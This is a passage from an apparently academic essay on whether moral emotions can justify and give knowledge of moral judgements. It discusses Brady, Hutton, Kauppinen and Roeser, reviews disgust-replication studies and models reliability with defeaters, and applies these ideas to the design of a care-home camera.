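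Suppose the engineer says the filming is degrading and a colleague asks him why. If he answered "Because it makes me indignant", she would still ask what about the filming made him indignant. But if she asked how he knew the towel was white, "I saw it" would normally be enough. In *Emotional Insight* (2013), Brady takes this difference as a sign that emotions don't justify value judgements but stand in for reasons we still have to find.

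As Deonna and Teroni describe Brady's view, emotions work rather like alarm bells. A noise wakes you in the night, you feel afraid, and you go downstairs to see whether there is anything to fear. If you meet a burglar, the burglar replaces your fear as your reason for thinking you are in danger. On this view, the engineer's colleagues should always ask for his reasons, and once they have them, they can leave his indignation out of the report.

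Mitchell (2017), in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, replies to two arguments of this kind by developing the analogy with perception. The first is that emotions can never be conclusive reasons, because it always makes sense to ask why someone has them. But a reason can give provisional justification without being conclusive. A witness's word is some evidence even before she explains how she knows what she told you. The second argument is that an emotion that justified a value judgement would have to justify itself. The simple view avoids this because, on that view, the information behind an emotion justifies it.

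Fred's case is also a problem for Brady's view, because an alarm is useful only if it prompts you to look for something you don't yet know. If you asked Fred after the broadcast why slavery is wrong, he might well describe the same suffering he used to think good consequences could outweigh. But before the broadcast he may have known about this suffering only in outline, as the engineer did when he wrote his risk assessment.

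Even if Brady is wrong about justification, he seems right about what to do next. A justified emotion rests on information, so the engineer should normally be able to say something about what he is responding to. If he has looked for a week and still can't, his indignation probably gives little support to his moral judgement. But we should allow some exceptions, because emotions can also respond to subtle cues that are hard to put into words.

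### Shortcuts and the final court of appeal

In *No Need to Get Emotional?*, Szigeti (2013) treats emotions as heuristics, mental shortcuts that answer a difficult question by answering an easier one. Many people judge how dangerous flying is by how easily they can remember a plane crash. Similarly, someone who wonders whether she has done wrong may check whether she feels guilty. This is quick, and in familiar situations it usually gives the right answer. Szigeti therefore accepts that emotions provide provisional justification, and even that they may sometimes do better than careful reflection. He rejects the view, which he attributes to David Hume and several contemporary philosophers, that emotions are the "highest court of appeal" when people disagree about values.

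One of his arguments concerns recalcitrant emotions, which persist even when the person judges them mistaken. Someone may know that she is safe on a high balcony and still fear falling. When we call her fear mistaken, we seem to be relying on something other than her fear.

Another argument is that people who each contribute a little to a shared harm, such as pollution, tend to feel much less guilt than if they had caused the same harm alone, even though their contribution may be very wrong. In one of his cases, Sophie must choose which of her two children will die, because otherwise both will. She feels something like guilt, but neither she nor anyone else can say for certain whether it is guilt or regret, so she can't use the feeling to judge whether she has done wrong.

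The point about shared harm applies to most technology. Dozens of people may have worked on the care-home camera without seeing anyone undress. The engineer is indignant because he happened to be at the monitor, while a colleague who set the system to keep its recordings for ten years may feel nothing.

*Response to Nancy Daukas* (Jones 2012) argues that recalcitrance also has advantages, because emotions that always agreed with our judgements could never correct a bad one. Szigeti agrees, and mentions Huckleberry Finn, who can't bring himself to turn in his friend Jim even though he believes he ought to. But Szigeti still wants reflection to decide which recalcitrant emotions to trust, and reflection needs moral premises of its own. We may believe that a polluter's small contribution is seriously wrong partly because of how we feel when we imagine a single victim. If so, we have used one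 emotion to help overrule another, and perhaps neither emotion nor reflection has final authority.

Hutton needs only provisional justification, which Szigeti grants. Szigeti also offers some guidance about when to ask for further reasons. A stranger staring at you while you undress is a very old kind of situation, so an emotional reaction to it is probably a good guide. Because a gradual leak of data from a thousand bedrooms is a much newer kind, a team should not be reassured if nobody is upset about it. This does not settle how often emotions go wrong, and Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, calls their unreliability a serious problem for moral empiricism.

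### Treating every emotion as evidence

Emotional dogmatism is the view that if an emotion makes something seem wrong to you, this alone justifies you in believing that it is wrong, unless you have a defeater. This view stops the regress immediately. The engineer's colleagues could give his belief some credit without first asking for his reasons, although they could still look for defeaters.

Harrison (2020), in *The prospects of emotional dogmatism*, argues that emotional dogmatism justifies too many beliefs. She borrows a case from Brady in which a member of a hiring committee has a negative emotion that makes a candidate seem untrustworthy. It's implausible that the emotion alone justifies his believing that the candidate is untrustworthy. Dogmatists can reply that the justification is only provisional and will be easily defeated.

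Harrison's own case is harder to answer. A woman who lives among racists badly wants to fit in, so she listens to their propaganda until people of certain ethnic groups begin to seem suspicious to her. As long as she remembers where these reactions came from, she has a defeater. But eventually she forgets, and the dogmatist then has to say that her reactions justify her beliefs, which implies that forgetting made those beliefs more reasonable.

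Michael Huemer, writing about memory, suggests that a belief you have kept is justified only if you were justified in adopting it. This doesn't help here, because the woman has a new reaction and forms a new belief with each new person she meets, rather than keeping an old belief.

In *Against Emotional Dogmatism*, Brogaard and Chudnoff (2016) argue that an emotion can't justify a belief in the immediate way that seeing can. When a toad jumps out of a pile of leaves, seeing it makes it stand out from the leaves, so you can think "that is greenish brown". Now suppose you see a child set fire to a cat and are filled with pity and revulsion. You were already aware of the child and the cat because you could see them. In their view, your emotion doesn't make you aware of anything more, so the wrongness never stands out as the toad did.

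These objections are convincing against dogmatism, but less so against the view that only *justified* emotions justify beliefs. The woman's suspicion is not a response to anything suspicious that people have done, so on the simple view it is unjustified whether or not she remembers its origin. Harrison herself argues in her doctoral thesis, *Affective Justification* (2021), that emotions can justify beliefs when they come from emotional competences that the person has learned. Carter argues in *Epistemic Perceptualism, Skill and the Regress Problem* that emotions can end the regress only if two kinds of emotional skill work together. If either is right, the engineer's colleagues should ask about him as well as about the filming, for example how he came to react to cameras as he does.

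### Feeling a value before reacting to it

Jean Moritz Müller thinks that Hutton and the dogmatists have misunderstood what emotions are. In his view, emotions are reactions to values, and you can't react to something you haven't registered. Before the engineer became indignant, he must already have had some sense that the filming was degrading. Müller calls this sense a value feeling. It presents something as having a certain value and isn't based on any other mental state. Naar (2023), in *Value Feelings*, compares an emotion that reacts to a value in this way to a reply to an email that has already arrived.

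If Müller is right, the engineer's value feeling justifies his belief, and his indignation adds no further justification. This would still support moral empiricism, since value feelings could stop the regress as well as emotions could. It would also mean that the engineer's colleagues should ask him what struck him before he became indignant.

Critics object that philosophers invented value feelings to save a theory, that there is no evidence for them, and that they are mysterious. Naar replies that people often say things like "something about his remark doesn't feel right" when they are not yet angry or sad, and may never be. Feeling disrespected also seems different from resenting the disrespect, and it makes sense to say that someone was afraid *because* he sensed the danger. In response to the charge of mystery, Naar points out that most of us have had the feeling that we left something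 at home without knowing what, and that psychologists study such feelings. He claims only that value feelings are a reasonable hypothesis, and admits that he may not accept them in the end.

Hutton thinks that another article by Mitchell has refuted the idea that emotions require a prior awareness of value. But Hutton's own examples can't settle whether they do. Barney would presumably lack value feelings as well as emotions, and Wilma could have both. We would need someone who senses that a thing is wrong but has no emotion about it. Mr Jaded, the teacher who recognises rudeness without reporting any emotion, might be that person. A value feeling would explain his judgements about as well as the unnoticed emotions Hutton suggests he has.

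The simple view answers Müller most directly. The engineer has to register something before he can be indignant, but registering the facts that make the filming degrading may be enough.

### Knowing that something is wrong and grasping it

In *How Emotions Grasp Value*, Kauppinen (2024) sees serious reasons to doubt that emotions justify value judgements, and he gives emotions a different role. His main example is from Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Jean, a bitter ex-convict, steals a coin from an orphan boy. He knows that it's wrong and doesn't care. Later, when he lies awake weeping with guilt and shame, he sees clearly how wrong it was. He already knew that the theft was wrong, so he must have gained something other than that knowledge.

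Kauppinen explains what it is to "grasp" a property with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white world. She knows from her reading that ripe tomatoes are red, but doesn't fully grasp what redness is until she sees one. To grasp a property in this way, you need an experience that reveals what it is to have that property.

According to Kauppinen, values are essentially things that call for a response, so only an experience that calls for a response can reveal them. Drawing on the Stoics, he argues that emotions are experiences of this kind. Guilt directs Jean to make amends and to treat what he did to the boy as a "presumptively decisive" reason to do so, meaning a reason to act on unless weighty considerations count against it. Jean fully grasps that he did wrong only if his guilt is fitting and he accepts that he has such a reason.

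Kauppinen therefore holds that an emotion is fitting if its object really provides a presumptively decisive reason to do what the emotion directs. It is fitting to be afraid of a gorilla that has escaped from its cage, but not of an overfriendly poodle. Indignation at an oppressive regime is fitting even when it would be too dangerous to protest. If an evil demon threatens to destroy the world unless you admire her, you have an excellent reason to do so, but your admiration still wouldn't be fitting. So the engineer's indignation could be fitting even if he would lose his job for complaining, and a bonus for cheerfulness would not make cheerfulness fitting.

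If grasping depends on emotion, people should struggle to grasp whatever their emotions don't respond to. Kauppinen mentions a study in which people were willing to give more towards treatment for one named child than towards the same treatment for a group of eight. The engineer may likewise grasp how bad the filming is for one resident but only know that there are forty residents.

Someone might object that Jean could grasp the wrongness of his theft without any emotion. Kauppinen replies that a neutral state couldn't reveal what it is for something to call for a response. This is persuasive if values essentially call for responses and fully grasping them requires experience, which he largely assumes.

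On this account, a colleague who feels nothing can still know that the filming is degrading, perhaps because an ethics committee told her. But she may find the wrong easier to explain away, since according to Kauppinen an emotion makes a wrong harder to ignore. An unfitting emotion can equally make someone ignore a good argument. So it makes sense to ask the engineer which feature of the filming he treats as decisive, and whether anything outweighs it.

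### How much depends on moral realism?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Hutton doesn't argue for realism, but he sets aside theories on which there is no moral knowledge. Realism also creates a difficulty for him, because if wrongness exists independently of us and doesn't cause anything, it's unclear how our indignation could track it. Hutton replies that whether an act is wrong depends on its non-moral features, and that this dependence follows patterns. Someone whose emotions follow the same patterns will tend to be indignant at wrongs, even though the wrongness has no effect on her. He admits that this is only a sketch. It doesn't explain why anyone's emotions would follow the right patterns.

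Philosophers disagree about what makes an emotion fitting. Deonna and Teroni point out that pride in your daughter's graduation is fitting partly because you are attached to her. But indignation at a father who beats his toddler seems fitting whether or not you care about the child. Objectivists conclude that an emotion fits when it matches a value that is really there, while subjectivists say it fits when it accords with the person's own concerns and commitments. If the subjectivists are right about morality, outrage at two men kissing might be fitting for Julia, who believes homosexuality is wrong, but not for Katherine, who does not.

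One of Szigeti's arguments also depends on realism about values, as he notes. A straight stick in water looks bent to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, he says, an emotion can't settle what is right just because normal people have it. But if being wrong simply meant being the kind of thing that makes normal people indignant, their indignation would settle the question.

The idea that we feel values directly is also easiest to understand if values exist independently of our feelings. But Kauppinen takes no position on what values are, and someone who isn't a realist can still ask the engineer what made him indignant, or find it odd that forgetting could improve the racist woman's beliefs. A design team can therefore ask for reasons without settling whether realism is true. The answer would matter if the engineer and the manager both gave good reasons and still disagreed about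 the camera. A realist would then have to say that one of them was mistaken, while a subjectivist could say that both of their emotions were fitting.

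## If moral emotions are often wrong, can they still give knowledge?

Suppose the engineer has good reasons for his indignation and the filming really is degrading. He may still not know that it is. If he gets just as indignant about half the devices he tests, and most of those are harmless, he was lucky to be right about this one. On a common view, a way of forming beliefs gives knowledge only if it is reliable, meaning that a large enough share of the beliefs it produces are true. Hutton similarly measures the reliability of emotions by the share that are fitting, and he concedes that for most people this share would be low.

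Other moral empiricists have tried to avoid this concession. According to Hutton, the philosopher Sabine Roeser denies that emotions are unreliable enough to cause a problem, and Christine Tappolet denies that knowledge requires a reliable process. Hutton accepts both claims they deny, but argues that people can form reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions.

### Bad training and passing noise

Hutton takes his ideal from the *Analects*, in which Confucius reports that by seventy he could do whatever his heart wanted and never behave improperly. Someone like that could trust every moral emotion he had. The rest of us have unfitting emotions for two reasons.

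One source of error is upbringing. Someone raised in a homophobic society will probably feel indignant when two men kiss, and she will feel it again the next time. The other is noise, meaning influences unrelated to the act, such as a hangover, a bad day or a neighbour's lawnmower. Noise is easier to catch because it comes and goes. If the engineer was indignant only because he had slept badly, he will probably feel differently when he watches the recording again on Thursday. But if he learned as a child that old people's bodies are shameful, he will react the same way and may take that as confirmation that he was right.

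### What a bad smell does to moral judgement

The best-known evidence of noise comes from experiments on incidental disgust, which is disgust at something other than the act being judged. Simone Schnall and colleagues describe four of them in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). In the first, people filled in a questionnaire about acts such as releasing a documentary against the wishes of immigrants who had not known they were being filmed. They sat beside a bin, which the experimenters had sprayed with "fart spray" for some of them. People who could smell the spray judged the acts more harshly. In the other three experiments, people sat at a filthy desk, recalled a disgusting experience or watched a man search a revolting toilet in the film *Trainspotting*. In these, the effect appeared only in people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

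Psychologists often express such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) put the effect at 0.75 for the smell, 0.27 for the film clip, 0.13 for the desk and 0.04 for the memory. They then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with about 5,000 participants, and got an average of 0.11, an effect that accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements.

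Even that estimate may be too high. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that experiments without an effect often went unpublished. If no studies were missing, the small ones would scatter evenly around the average, but too many of the published ones were on the high side. Landy and Goodwin applied a standard correction that adds the studies needed to restore the balance. It added ten, and the average for the published work fell to −0.01. They chose a version that generally adds more studies than the alternative, so the correction may go slightly too far. On the other hand, some participants may simply have been annoyed with an experimenter who sat them at a filthy desk, which would have inflated the original figures.

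Hutton calls all the evidence on noise provisional, but he thinks the effect of smells holds up because Landy and Goodwin found a larger average effect for smells and tastes (0.37). But they based this average on only eight effect sizes and did not correct it for missing studies. The two largest, both above 1, came from a single experiment in which 54 people had a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water.

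In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues report eleven repetitions of that experiment with 1,137 participants. Participants were told the study was about arm movements. Each drank a shot of Swedish Bitters, fruit punch or water and rated how wrong certain acts were, such as a man cooking and eating his dead dog. In the original experiment, judgements were much harsher after the bitter drink than after water (*d* = 1.09). In the repetitions, the average ratings out of 100 were 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. Among people who had not guessed the study's purpose, the bitter drink raised ratings by 4.5 points compared with water, but the punch raised them by almost as much. Few people found the punch disgusting, so disgust probably doesn't explain the increase.

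A recent experiment with smells also offers little evidence that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 36 students judge the same acts on three occasions, with an open bottle of fishy essence, strawberry essence or water in front of them. The fishy smell made almost no difference compared with water (*d* of about 0.1), although 36 people are far too few to rule out a small effect. The students judged harmful acts more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry smell (*d* = 0.41), but the strawberry smell may have made them more lenient. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* (2016) reports no direct effect of disgust in two samples totalling 1,412 people, and no sign that sensitivity to bodily states made a difference.

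After a failed replication of a related finding about cleanliness, Schnall objected in *Clean Data* that participants had given so many extreme ratings that the ratings had little room to go up (a ceiling effect). This objection seems weaker against Ghelfi and colleagues, whose average ratings were around 70 out of 100.

A foul smell seems to change moral judgements very little, if at all. Other irrelevant influences may matter more. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, found that people judged offences more harshly with a hand in ice water than with a hand in imitation vomit. To produce a false belief, disgust would have to make an innocent act seem wrong, but most of these experiments measured how severely people condemned an act. Landy and Goodwin found 13 experiments about acts with no moral significance. Their average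 effect was slightly larger (0.21), but it was not statistically significant in the unpublished experiments.

Lasting differences in how easily people are disgusted seem to matter more than incidental disgust. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily someone is disgusted in general and how harshly they judge. The corresponding figure for incidental disgust, before any correction, is 0.06. A correlation can't show that disgust causes the harsher judgments or that those judgments are mistaken. But a design team should probably worry more about how easily its members are disgusted in general than about a bad smell in the room.

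### Reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions

Hutton's solution is to stop believing some of one's emotions, and he introduces it with an example about eyesight. Of the things Amina and Saira seem to see, 99% are really there by day, but only half are at night. If each has 500 visual experiences by day and 500 at night, Amina, who believes everything she seems to see, forms 1,000 beliefs, of which 745 are true. Saira believes nothing she seems to see at night, so she forms only 500 beliefs, but 495 of them (99%) are true. Her eyesight is no better than Amina's, but her beliefs are more reliable because she treats darkness as a defeater, a reason not to believe what she seems to see.

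Moral emotions would need a similar warning, something that accompanies unfitting emotions more often than fitting ones. Hutton's main example is a negative metaemotion, such as embarrassment at one's own indignation. He supposes that Amina has 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 are fitting and 200 are not. If she formed a belief from each one, 80% of her beliefs would be true. But she has negative metaemotions about 160 of the unfitting emotions and 40 of the fitting ones, and she suspends judgement in those cases. That leaves 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so 95% of her beliefs are true.

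She can also heed feelings of doubt. Suppose that doubt also accompanies 200 of her emotions, that four out of five of these are again unfitting, and that the doubt mostly coincides with her embarrassment. Heeding it still leads her to set aside another 32 unfitting emotions, along with 8 more fitting ones. Amina now has 752 true beliefs and 8 false ones, which makes her 98.9% reliable. Hutton compares her to a gardener who misidentifies one or two flowers in a hundred. When the gardener correctly identifies a fuchsia, we would normally say that she knows it is a fuchsia.

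He explains why this is knowledge using virtue reliabilism, which treats a sufficiently reliable habit of forming beliefs as an intellectual virtue. A true belief counts as knowledge if the reliability of the habit best explains why the person got it right. So the engineer can know that the filming is degrading if he usually suspends judgement when his indignation embarrasses him, and felt no embarrassment this time. A colleague who had the same emotions but always trusted his indignation would be right that the filming is degrading, but he wouldn't have knowledge.

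### Moods, conflicting beliefs and other people

Some moods also alert people to possible wrongdoing. In one of Hutton's examples, Lixin has been mugged, cheated and insulted while backpacking. He has good reason to feel ill at ease, and his suspicion of a roommate at the hostel may well be fitting. Someone who wakes up irritable for no reason she can find should be more careful about trusting her suspicions, because nothing in her surroundings makes wrongdoing more likely.

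Noticing such a mood takes skill, which Hutton thinks people could develop through mindfulness meditation. There is a little evidence for this. Landy and Goodwin cite experiments in which incidental disgust affected only people who were bad at telling their own emotions apart, or who scored low on mindfulness. But *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust* (Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka, 2023) repeated the basic comparison from the mindfulness experiment with 498 people and found no effect of disgust, where the original *d* had been 0.88. This result is hard to interpret because the disgust task didn't make participants report more disgust than the control group did.

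An emotion can also conflict with what a person already believes. The engineer might be indignant about the camera but see no relevant difference between it and a nurse looking in through a window, which he considers harmless. Or he might believe that he is usually unfair to this manager. Most adults have many moral beliefs, and if these are moderately accurate, unfitting emotions will conflict with them more often than fitting ones will. Hutton adds that these beliefs could themselves have come from earlier emotions. A rough first set of beliefs would filter out some unfitting emotions, so the next set would be more accurate, and so on.

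This warning creates a problem for the cases that made moral empiricism attractive. Fred's horror at slavery conflicted with a theory he had thought through, and Tolstoy's horror at the guillotine conflicted with his belief in progress. If they had treated the conflict as a defeater, neither would have changed his mind, at least not straight away. Hutton could reply that defeaters can be defeated. Fred might suspend judgement, find a week later that he is still horrified and not embarrassed about it, and begin to doubt his theory instead. That seems reasonable, but suspending judgement doesn't give Fred a way to decide which side of the conflict to trust.

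Other people's reactions are the last warning on Hutton's list. A colleague may look doubtful, feel nothing at the same scene or notice that the engineer is in a foul mood. Her different perspective can help even if she is no better a judge than he is.

### How good do the warnings have to be?

Hutton's percentages are illustrations, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real ones without an independent way of finding out what is right. So we should check what happens when they change. Let *b* be the share of a person's emotions that are fitting, *c* the share of unfitting emotions that the warnings catch, and *f* the share of fitting emotions that they wrongly flag. If she suspends judgement at every warning, the share of her remaining beliefs that are true is

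*b*(1 − *f*) / [*b*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)]

In the model with metaemotions alone, *b* is 0.8, *c* is 0.8 and *f* is only 0.05, since the warnings flag just 40 of the 800 fitting emotions. For 1,000 emotions, different assumptions give these results:

| Fitting emotions (*b*) | Unfitting ones caught (*c*) | Fitting ones wrongly flagged (*f*) | True beliefs | False beliefs | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
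| 80% | 80% | 5% | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 640 | 160 | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 640 | 40 | 94% |
| 80% | 40% | 2.5% | 780 | 120 | 87% |
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 90 | 490 | 16% |

In the second row, the warnings are spread at random, so Amina discards fitting and unfitting emotions in equal proportion and is still right 80% of the time. General self-doubt, such as distrusting one feeling in five regardless of which it is, therefore leaves an engineer with fewer beliefs, which are no more likely to be right.

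Hutton says Amina's metaemotions are no more reliable than her emotions, since both are wrong one time in five. But if we also count the times when she is rightly *not* embarrassed, her metaemotions are right for 920 of her 1,000 emotions. In the third row, they are wrong about one in five fitting emotions and one in five unfitting ones, which seems a fairer test. She is still about 94% reliable, so the model still works, but she now gives up 160 true beliefs instead of 40. Reliability doesn't measure this loss, but the loss matters to the resident if the engineer dismisses his own fitting objection.

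The number of warnings makes a bigger difference. In the fourth row, Amina's metaemotions are as accurate as in Hutton's model but only half as frequent. Her reliability falls to 87%, because 120 unfitting emotions now come without any warning.

The last two rows describe someone whose emotions are mostly unfitting, as Katherine's are when she sees gay couples, and as even a good judge's might be about an unfamiliar technology. The warnings that make 94% of Amina's beliefs true make only 63% of this person's beliefs true, so more than a third are still false. Her warnings may also be less accurate than the table assumes. If her upbringing shaped her metaemotions as well, they might be right only 30% of the time. A fitting emotion would then be more likely to embarrass her than an unfitting one, and the more she heeded her embarrassment, the less reliable her beliefs would be. A man who grew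 up despising weakness, for example, might be ashamed of his compassion but never of his contempt.

### Warnings that fail together

Hutton compares several imperfect warnings to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, which you can see through only if their holes line up. In his model, embarrassment misses 40 unfitting emotions, and doubt catches 32 of those. That is 80%, the same share that doubt catches of all unfitting emotions. So although Hutton says the two warnings overlap a lot, in his model they are statistically independent for unfitting emotions. If doubt caught only 8 of the 40, Amina would be 95.9% reliable instead of 98.9%, hardly better than with embarrassment alone.

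Hutton's figure for two people rests on the same assumption. He supposes that you and someone you are talking to each have a 95% chance of getting some warning about an unfitting emotion. Each of you misses 5%, so you both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and at least one of you gets a warning 99.75% of the time. This is the chance of catching an unfitting emotion, not the share of your beliefs that are true. We can multiply the two numbers only if the other person is no more likely to miss a warning when you miss one, as Hutton stipulates. Suppose instead that whenever you miss one, the other person has a 50% chance of missing it too. You would then both miss 2.5% of unfitting emotions, ten times as many. If you both missed exactly the same ones, the figure would stay at 95%.

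Errors in different people's moral emotions are more plausibly independent when they come from noise than when they come from upbringing. Two colleagues will seldom both have a hangover, or both have quarrelled with the manager, on the same morning. But they may well have learned the same prejudices, especially if they share a background, as members of many design teams do.

Consulting more people also makes it more likely that someone will object to a fitting emotion. If each of ten colleagues independently objected to 20% of the engineer's fitting emotions, and he suspended judgement whenever anyone objected, he would rely on only about 11% of them (0.8^10). So he should ask his colleagues why they disagree before he suspends judgement.

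### What Hutton concedes

Hutton claims only that many ordinary people can meet his conditions. Someone who doesn't regularly notice the warnings, or who notices them and keeps believing anyway, gains no knowledge from her emotions. Skill won't help a person whose unfitting emotions come with too few warnings. Hutton also accepts that some people's emotions are so out of line with morality that no amount of attention to defeaters would give them knowledge.

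It can be hard to tell whether you are one of these people. Amina and Katherine may both feel indignant, search for embarrassment or doubt and find none, and hear no objection from their friends. Amina's belief may still be knowledge while Katherine's is not, and neither would notice a difference by examining herself further. The engineer could count how many of his past objections he still endorsed after learning more about the device. This would be some evidence of his reliability, but not independent evidence, since he would be using his own moral views to judge his objections.

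Hutton does not answer some more radical challenges. He thinks that if there were compelling arguments for Fred's old utilitarianism, or for the view that nothing is right or wrong, everyone's moral emotions would probably be misleading beyond repair. He also does not reply to evolutionary debunking arguments, which typically hold that natural selection favoured emotions that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were fitting. He does suggest that his account indirectly strengthens the case against utilitarianism, because it gives us a reason to take emotions that conflict with it seriously. But that reason depends on our emotions being fitting often enough, which a utilitarian like Fred would have denied before he watched *Roots*.

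## What can moral emotions reveal about a technology that risk calculations miss?

The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that the usual risk calculations leave out much of what makes a technology right or wrong, and that people need emotions to notice it. If a design team could learn the same things from an ordinary risk assessment, it might have no use for emotions, even if they can give people moral knowledge.

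### Three designs with the same expected harm

Engineers and policymakers generally define a risk as the probability of an unwanted consequence multiplied by its size, as Roeser notes in *Emotional Engineers* (2010). If *n* people each face a probability *p* of a harm of size *h*, the expected harm is *n* × *p* × *h*.

Suppose the company that makes the care-home camera wants to keep recordings from the bedrooms to improve its software. The harm to avoid is that strangers get hold of a resident's recordings. All forty residents would benefit from better software, and the company is considering three designs:

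| Design | Whose recordings the company keeps | Did they agree? | Yearly chance of a leak for each | Expected leaks a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | All 40 residents | Yes | 1% | 0.4 |
| B | All 40 residents | Nobody asked them | 1% | 0.4 |
| C | The 10 residents on the ground floor | Nobody asked them | 4% | 0.4 |

Someone who looks only at the last column has no reason to prefer any of these designs. But the residents accept the risk in design A, while the company imposes it on them in design B. In design C, ten people bear all the risk, and the other thirty still benefit. Roeser says that whether a risk is acceptable depends on things like whether people take it voluntarily, how the risks and benefits are distributed, and what the alternatives are. One alternative here might be to use recordings of actors.

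A defender of the calculation could try to include consent by adding a penalty *c* for every resident whom the company fails to ask. The expected harm is then 0.4*h* for A, 0.4*h* + 40*c* for B and 0.4*h* + 10*c* for C. This correctly ranks A first, but it also ranks C above B, because C leaves fewer people unasked. The calculation would need another term for the unfairness of C. Someone would have to decide how large to make each term, and knowing the probability of a leak wouldn't help them decide.

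### Which emotion points to what

Roeser thinks different emotions alert people to different moral features. Indignation can indicate that a technology imposes a risk on people against their will. Sympathy and empathy can help people see whether risks and benefits are distributed fairly. Fear can point to a threat to well-being, and enthusiasm to a benefit. So the engineer might be indignant about B but not A, and sympathy with the residents on the ground floor might turn him against C.

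These pairings are rough. He could also be indignant about the unfairness of C, or feel so much sympathy for residents who fall that he wants the better software whatever the residents say. Deonna and Teroni's test of comparing reactions would help identify his objection. If A upsets him just as much as B, his objection isn't about consent.

A more serious problem is that he may not need an emotion to find these differences. In *Passion for the Art of Morally Responsible Technology Development* (2019), Roeser and Steinert mention that ethicists who study risk already have criteria for acceptable risks, including informed consent and fair distribution. A colleague who felt nothing could apply these criteria and object to both B and C. The three designs show that expected harm leaves something out, but they don't show that we need emotions to find it.

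Emotions are probably most useful for noticing problems that nobody has put on the list. Roeser argues that moral situations are too varied for simple rules to cover, especially when a new technology creates unforeseen ones. The resident who turned to the wall had signed a consent form, so the colleague with the list would have ticked the box for consent. The engineer's indignation gave him a reason to ask whether her signature was enough.

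Emotions also influence whether people put up with a technology. Roeser and Steinert call this acceptance and distinguish it from acceptability, which is whether it is morally right that people should put up with it. For example, someone who dreads computers may refuse to use an acceptable one. If a charming advertisement made all forty residents fond of the camera, they might accept design B without complaint, but this would not make it any more acceptable.

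### Engineers who cultivate their emotions

Roeser concludes that engineers should cultivate their moral emotions, because engineers can change a product before it exposes anyone to risk, while policymakers often get involved only once it exists. Noëmi Manders-Huits and Michael Zimmer have proposed that design teams include a "values advocate", such as a philosopher or social scientist, but Roeser doubts that every team could have one. She recommends role-playing games and literature courses for engineering students, and a phase in each design project when engineers and stakeholders discuss their emotions and the concerns behind them.

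One of her examples is a team designing a trailer. The engineers knew they could make it safer, but they didn't explore this because the client hadn't asked for it. The client had no technical expertise and didn't know a safer design was possible. Simone van der Burg and Anke van Gorp, who described the case, argue that the engineers should have used their imagination, for example by empathising with possible victims of an accident.

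Empathy might well have helped, but the engineers already knew the most important fact. They seem to have lacked a sense that they had to act on it. An emotion can be valuable because it makes someone act, even when they learn nothing new from it. Roeser also relies on emotion as a motive when she hopes that engineers who care will check things outside their official duties, and so prevent accidents like the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which followed many small mistakes by different people.

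She also cites a survey in which nanotechnology experts worried more than the public about some risks, and concludes that experts should treat their own worries as warnings. This seems sensible, and it counters the stereotype of the calm expert and the frightened public. But the experts may be worried because of something they know, and if so, their colleagues could learn more by asking them what it is.

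Roeser and the design researcher Pieter Desmet describe emotions as gateways to values. When a product touches on something that matters to people, they respond with an emotion, and designers can work back from the emotion to the value. In *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility* (2023), Roeser and Steinert give the example of an engineer who feels uncomfortable about cutting costs because the product might become less safe. They want companies to give employees a chance to voice such feelings, but acknowledge that hardly any research exists on how to include emotions systematically when developing risky technologies. Education researchers haven't studied the subject much either. The systematic review *Emotions in Engineering Ethics Education* includes only twelve papers that mention moral emotions other than empathy.

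Calling emotions a "gateway" to values could mean that they lead designers to what a person considers valuable or to what is actually valuable. Roeser and Steinert's 2019 article supports the idea with research showing that people's values help to explain their emotions about a technology. This research is evidence only for the first meaning, so designers who use emotions as gateways still need the kind of scrutiny that Van de Poel recommends for stakeholders' stated values.

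### What Damasio's patients show

Roeser relies on studies of patients with brain damage to show that reason alone isn't enough for moral judgement. The best-known patient is EVR, whose case the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published in 1985. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes him as a responsible man until the age of 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour left him with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. He then lost his job for being unreliable, went bankrupt, saw his marriage end, and had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored average or better on virtually all standard tests of intelligence, language and attention.

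Patients like EVR tend to feel less emotion, including guilt and empathy. Roeser argues that they can still make general moral judgements but can't judge particular situations, and concludes that emotions are necessary for moral knowledge. *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?* (Hayenhjelm, 2020) quotes a passage in which Roeser calls them "amygdala patients", but their damage is in a different part of the brain.

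One experiment suggests that feelings can guide people before they have worked out what to do. In the Iowa Gambling Task, participants choose cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. The wins and losses are too complicated to track consciously. Healthy people eventually start to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and they learn to avoid it. Patients with damage to the brain's ventromedial prefrontal cortex don't sweat beforehand and keep choosing the bad decks. However, the task is about losing money, and researchers still disagree about why these patients do badly.

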